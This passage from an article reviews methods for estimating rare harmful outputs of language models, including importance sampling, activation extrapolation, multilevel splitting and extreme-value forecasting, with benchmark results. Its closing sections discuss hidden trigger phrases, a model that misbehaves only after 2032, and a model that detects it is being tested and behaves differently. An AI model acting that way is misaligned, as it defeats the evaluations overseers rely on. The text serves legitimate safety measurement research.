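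Winer believes that such monitoring is necessary for methods that stay reliable on adversarial networks, but nobody has shown that it is sufficient. Wu and colleagues also think that methods for learned networks will probably need access to the training trajectory, and that methods for adversarially chosen networks will need information about how the weights were selected. A model's developer could record this information during training, but anyone who downloads only the published weights would not have it.

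## Measured rare outputs of trained language models

Researchers can already estimate the probabilities of some rare outputs of trained language models without infinite-width theory. They sample from a distribution in which the output is more common, or they extrapolate a trend from ordinary outputs to rare ones. A guarantee based on infinite-width theory would have to be more accurate or more trustworthy than these methods to be useful.

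### A test with one rare token

Wu and Hilton chose a problem small enough to check by brute force. Their models are transformers with one, two and four layers, all of width 512, trained on web text and code. The models always output the token with the highest logit, so all the randomness comes from the input. The rare event is the model outputting one particular token chosen in advance.

The eight input distributions included hexadecimal strings, fragments of Python code and strings of Spanish words. The tokens in each input were independent, so the text was mostly nonsense but the probability of every input was known exactly.

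To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each distribution. They then selected up to 256 target tokens per distribution, with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times. In that many ordinary samples, even the most common of these tokens would appear less than once on average.

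### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution q, under which the event is more common, and corrects for the change. If p(x) is the original probability of input x, then

P(event) = average over q of [p(x)/q(x) if the event happens, 0 otherwise].

If the target token appears on 10% of inputs sampled from q, and each of those inputs is ten million times less likely under p than under q, the estimate is 0.1 × 10⁻⁷, or one in 100 million. A few hundred samples are enough to get this estimate.

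The hard part is choosing q. Wu and Hilton tried two ways, both of which use gradients to find tokens that raise the target's logit. The first keeps the input tokens independent and makes the helpful ones more common. It can miss combinations, such as a logit that is high only when the last two tokens match. The second takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time. It accepts or rejects each change so that, in the long run, it visits inputs in proportion to

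p(x) · exp(M_t(x)/T),

where M_t(x) is the target's logit and T controls how strongly the walk favours high logits.

### Activation extrapolation

Importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the rare output, which can be infeasible. For example, nobody can find an input that makes a cryptographic hash function give a chosen output, yet the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random. Activation extrapolation is meant for such cases. It runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to the activations, and calculates how much of that distribution lies in the region that produces the rare output.

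The simplest version treats the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit as Gaussian. Wu and Hilton's main version, quadratic logit decomposition, splits the final hidden activations into two uncorrelated parts, a and b, and pairs every observed a with every observed b. About 65,000 samples give 4.3 billion combinations, and a sorting trick avoids checking them one by one.

If the event needs an unusual a and an unusual b, each with probability one in 10,000, the samples will contain six or seven of each. If a and b are independent, both will be unusual together with probability one in 100 million. But a and b can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other. With far more samples, the method improved but levelled off while still less accurate than importance sampling, which suggests that the independence assumption limited its accuracy.

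Wu and Hilton scored the methods with the Itakura–Saito loss,

p/r − ln(p/r) − 1,

where p is now the true probability and r the estimate. An estimate ten times too high costs 1.4 and one ten times too low costs 6.7. The average losses were:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian fit | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
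| Importance sampling, independent tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling gave the best results, with the random walk doing best in the largest model. But a loss of 1.48 is equivalent to overestimating every probability by a factor of about 11. The results also varied a lot between input distributions.

The weak result for the Gaussian fit is a reason for caution about width-based methods. In a talk about this work, Hilton said the Gaussian body of the logit distribution did not capture its tails well. This doesn't contradict the limit theorems, which concern random weights, but the cumulant method for random networks starts from a Gaussian over inputs.

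Wu and Hilton still think activation extrapolation is worth developing, partly because it could help with training. Training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate amounts to finding bad inputs and training on them, which developers already do, but training it to lower an activation-based estimate could work without finding any bad inputs.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting breaks one rare event into several steps that are each much more common. Suppose a score measures how close an input is to causing the event, and four thresholds lead up to it. If 1% of inputs pass the first threshold, 1% of those pass the second, and so on, the probability of the event is

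0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁸.

About 100 of the 10,000 samples at each level pass. The algorithm copies these until it has 10,000 again, then changes each copy at random while keeping it above the current threshold. The calculation uses 40,000 samples, plus the computation needed for the random changes. Direct sampling would need 100 million inputs to produce the event once on average.

The estimate is too low if the levels miss one of the ways the event can happen. Suppose a trigger phrase also causes the event, and one input in a million contains the phrase. Containing only part of the phrase doesn't affect an input's score, so the thresholds don't select for it, and small random changes never complete the phrase. The true probability is then about 1.01 × 10⁻⁶, but 99% of runs start with no input containing the phrase and give an estimate near 10⁻⁸, about 100 times too low.

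*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies multilevel splitting to the final hidden activations of Wu and Hilton's models. The score is the target's logit minus the highest other logit, so the event happens when the score reaches zero. The algorithm follows 2,000 points in activation space and keeps the highest-scoring 40% at each level. Estimating a probability of one in a billion therefore takes about 23 levels.

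After each selection, the points take 900 random steps. These steps need a formula for how likely each activation is, and Parulekar and Liu use a fitted distribution with heavier tails than a Gaussian. The method therefore estimates the event's probability under the fitted distribution, which may differ from its probability under the real inputs. Some activations it reaches may not correspond to any text.

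The choice of tail can greatly affect the estimates. In a small test on hexadecimal strings, a Gaussian tail made 11 of 12 estimates at least 1,000 times too low. The paper's standard heavy-tailed choice did this for one of the 12, and an even heavier tail did it for none. The choice made much less difference on the other two input distributions in that test.

### The loss decides the winner

Importance sampling often returns an estimate of exactly zero, which makes the Itakura–Saito loss infinite. Wu and Hilton dealt with this by adjusting each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. Someone estimating an unknown risk wouldn't have those true probabilities.

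Parulekar and Liu score the raw estimates instead. Their loss is

p^(α−2) · ∫ₚʳ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt,

where a tiny ε keeps it finite at r = 0. The loss is proper, which means that a method minimises its expected score by giving its honest best estimate. At α = 1.5 it treats overestimates and underestimates about equally. A tenfold error costs about 3, a hundredfold error about 16, and an estimate of zero about 103 if the truth is one in 100 million. At α = 2 it is close to the Itakura–Saito loss and punishes underestimates much more.

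| Method | α = 1.5, 1 layer | α = 1.5, 2 layers | α = 1.5, 4 layers | α = 2, 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilevel splitting | 17 | 51 | 28 | 4,500 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 67 | 54 | 47 | 860 |
| Importance sampling, independent tokens | 225 | 443 | 707 | 540,000 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 456 | 453 | 380 | 280,000 |

Without the fitted curve, importance sampling drops from first place to last. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug that had made quadratic logit decomposition perform worse. Multilevel splitting does best when both kinds of error count equally, although its lead in the two-layer model is very small. It also takes 300 to 400 times as long per token as quadratic logit decomposition.

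Quadratic logit decomposition performs best at α = 2 because it tends to overestimate, which is the safer direction for a warning system. But some of its estimates must have been far too low on hexadecimal strings in the two-layer model, where its average loss at α = 2 was about 14,600. Overestimates can't explain a loss that large, since even an estimate of 1 for an event with probability one in a billion gives a loss of only about 20.

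The benchmark is also noisy. An event with probability one in a billion happens only about four times in 4.3 billion samples, so its measured probability has a relative error of about 48%. Leaving out the rarest tokens weakens the case for multilevel splitting at α = 1.5, especially in the two-layer model.

Repeating multilevel splitting wouldn't reveal most of its errors. Parulekar and Liu ran it five times on each of 264 tokens, and estimates for the same token typically differed by less than a factor of 1.3. Across tokens, however, the standard deviation of the error ranged from a factor of about 5 to more than 1,000, depending on the model and the inputs.

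### Whole answers

Wu and Hilton acknowledge that a developer worried about one token could block it. Harmful behaviour usually takes many tokens, and deployed models often sample them at random, so the same request can get a safe answer once and a harmful one later.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured rare harmful outputs from five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests. When Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B picked the most likely token at every step, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

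To estimate the probability of rare harmful answers with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues build an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its hidden activations. They sample answers from a blend of the unsafe and original models, then weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the blend. If half the sampled answers are harmful and each is 5,000 times less likely under the original model than under the blend, the estimate is 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000. Their estimates generally agreed with those from brute-force sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

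Small changes in wording greatly changed the probability of harm. For Microsoft's Phi-4, one request had an estimated harm probability of 5 × 10⁻¹². The most harmful of 25 rewordings had a probability of 0.0015, 300 million times higher. The 10,000 direct samples used for comparison were too few to check the smaller number. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate for the same request was zero, while one rewording gave 0.14. The zero probably means that the unsafe version of the model did not produce the relevant answers, because the original model gives almost any text some positive probability.

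In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) sample rare answers without building an unsafe model. They cut a completed text at a random point, let the model write a new ending, and accept or reject the change so that the sequence of texts drifts towards unusual ones. They combine several of these sequences, run with different strengths of drift, to estimate the original probabilities. They demonstrate the method on a small model that writes children's stories, where the rare event is a story that is very hard to read.

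### Forecasting from a smaller test

Jones and colleagues instead ask how bad the worst query will be when a model gets many more queries than anyone tested. They start with each query's elicitation probability, its chance of producing the bad behaviour. Let Q(n) be the level of elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds. Extreme-value theory, which describes the largest values in a random sample, suggests that −ln Q(n) should fall as a power of n.

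Suppose −ln Q is 20 for the top 1% of queries and 15 for the top 0.1%. Every tenfold increase in n then multiplies it by 0.75:

| One query in | −ln Q | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1,000 | 15 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10,000 | 11.25 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 100,000 | 8.4 | 0.0002 |

The last two rows are forecasts. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test set.

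The tests of the method used requests to Claude models for dangerous chemical and biological information. Most measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, to save computation. Forecasts based on 100 to 1,000 queries predicted the highest probability of harmful output among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. They were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time.

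Forecasting the chance of at least one harmful output was somewhat easier. Forecasts based on 1,000 queries were off by an average factor of about 20 for deployments of up to 500,000 queries. The chance of at least one harmful output can be high even if no single query is very dangerous, because small risks add up over many queries.

The forecast assumes that the worst queries continue the trend among the tested ones. A hidden trigger could make that assumption false. If one query in 50,000 contains a phrase that always causes the behaviour, a test of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of missing the phrase, and the ten highest probabilities in the test may show no sign of it.

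### Estimates and upper bounds

An upper bound should come with a known limit on the chance that it is too low. The estimates above have no such limit, even when they are unbiased (right on average over many runs). In the multilevel example, 99% of runs give about 10⁻⁸, far below the true value of 10⁻⁶. The other 1% happen to start with the trigger phrase and give about 10⁻⁴, which brings the average over all runs close to the true value.

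By Markov's inequality, an unbiased estimate of a probability that can't be negative is at least 20 times too high in at most 5% of runs. Dividing the estimate by 20 therefore gives a lower bound on the true probability with 95% confidence. This doesn't help show that a model is safe, which requires an upper bound.

Importance sampling can give a valid upper bound, but it may be no better than the bound from direct testing. Suppose 10% of the answers come from the original model and the rest from an unsafe version. The mixture then produces harmful answers at least a tenth as often as the original model does. If N samples from the mixture contain no harmful answers, the 3/N rule puts the original model's rate below about 30/N. This is ten times the bound that N harmless samples from the original model would give.

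Parulekar and Liu describe their method as empirical risk estimation and say that it doesn't certify safety. A theorem about width could add to this method if it ruled out large underestimates. The transformer experiments can't show whether width helps prevent them, because Wu and Hilton's models all have the same width.

### Defining harm and choosing inputs

All these methods need a program that identifies harmful outputs and an input distribution, but the developer of a deployed system has neither in full.

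Angell and colleagues use another language model as the judge and note that such judges make mistakes. For rare events, even a good judge may not be accurate enough. If it wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000 and the true rate of harm is one in a million, the measured rate is about 100 times the true rate. More samples also won't reveal a type of harm that the judge always misses.

Choosing the input distribution is also difficult, because people may not know how to write the most worrying inputs. For a model that waits until 2032 to misbehave, Hilton suggests randomising the details of fake news articles, such as the president's name. Suppose the model checks three details, and a random choice passes each check one time in 1,000. If the choices are independent, one article in a billion triggers the bad behaviour. An estimator that can find the three checks inside the model could detect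 this without producing a convincing article, although someone would still have to think of randomising the right details.

A valid bound on a model's failure rate can become much weaker when the inputs change. Suppose a developer shows that a model fails on at most one test input in 100 million, and that every failure depends on one trigger phrase. At a billion queries a day, the bound allows ten failures a day. If the phrase becomes 1,000 times more common in use, the bound rises to one in 100,000, or 10,000 failures a day. To keep the limit at ten failures a day, the developer would need an original bound of one in 100 billion, which takes about 300 billion trials without a failure instead of 300 million. Even if only 1% of the failures depended on the phrase, the failure rate would rise about elevenfold.

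A model may also behave differently in tests than in use. Hilton points out that an intelligent model would probably notice inconsistencies in faked articles and work out that it was being tested.
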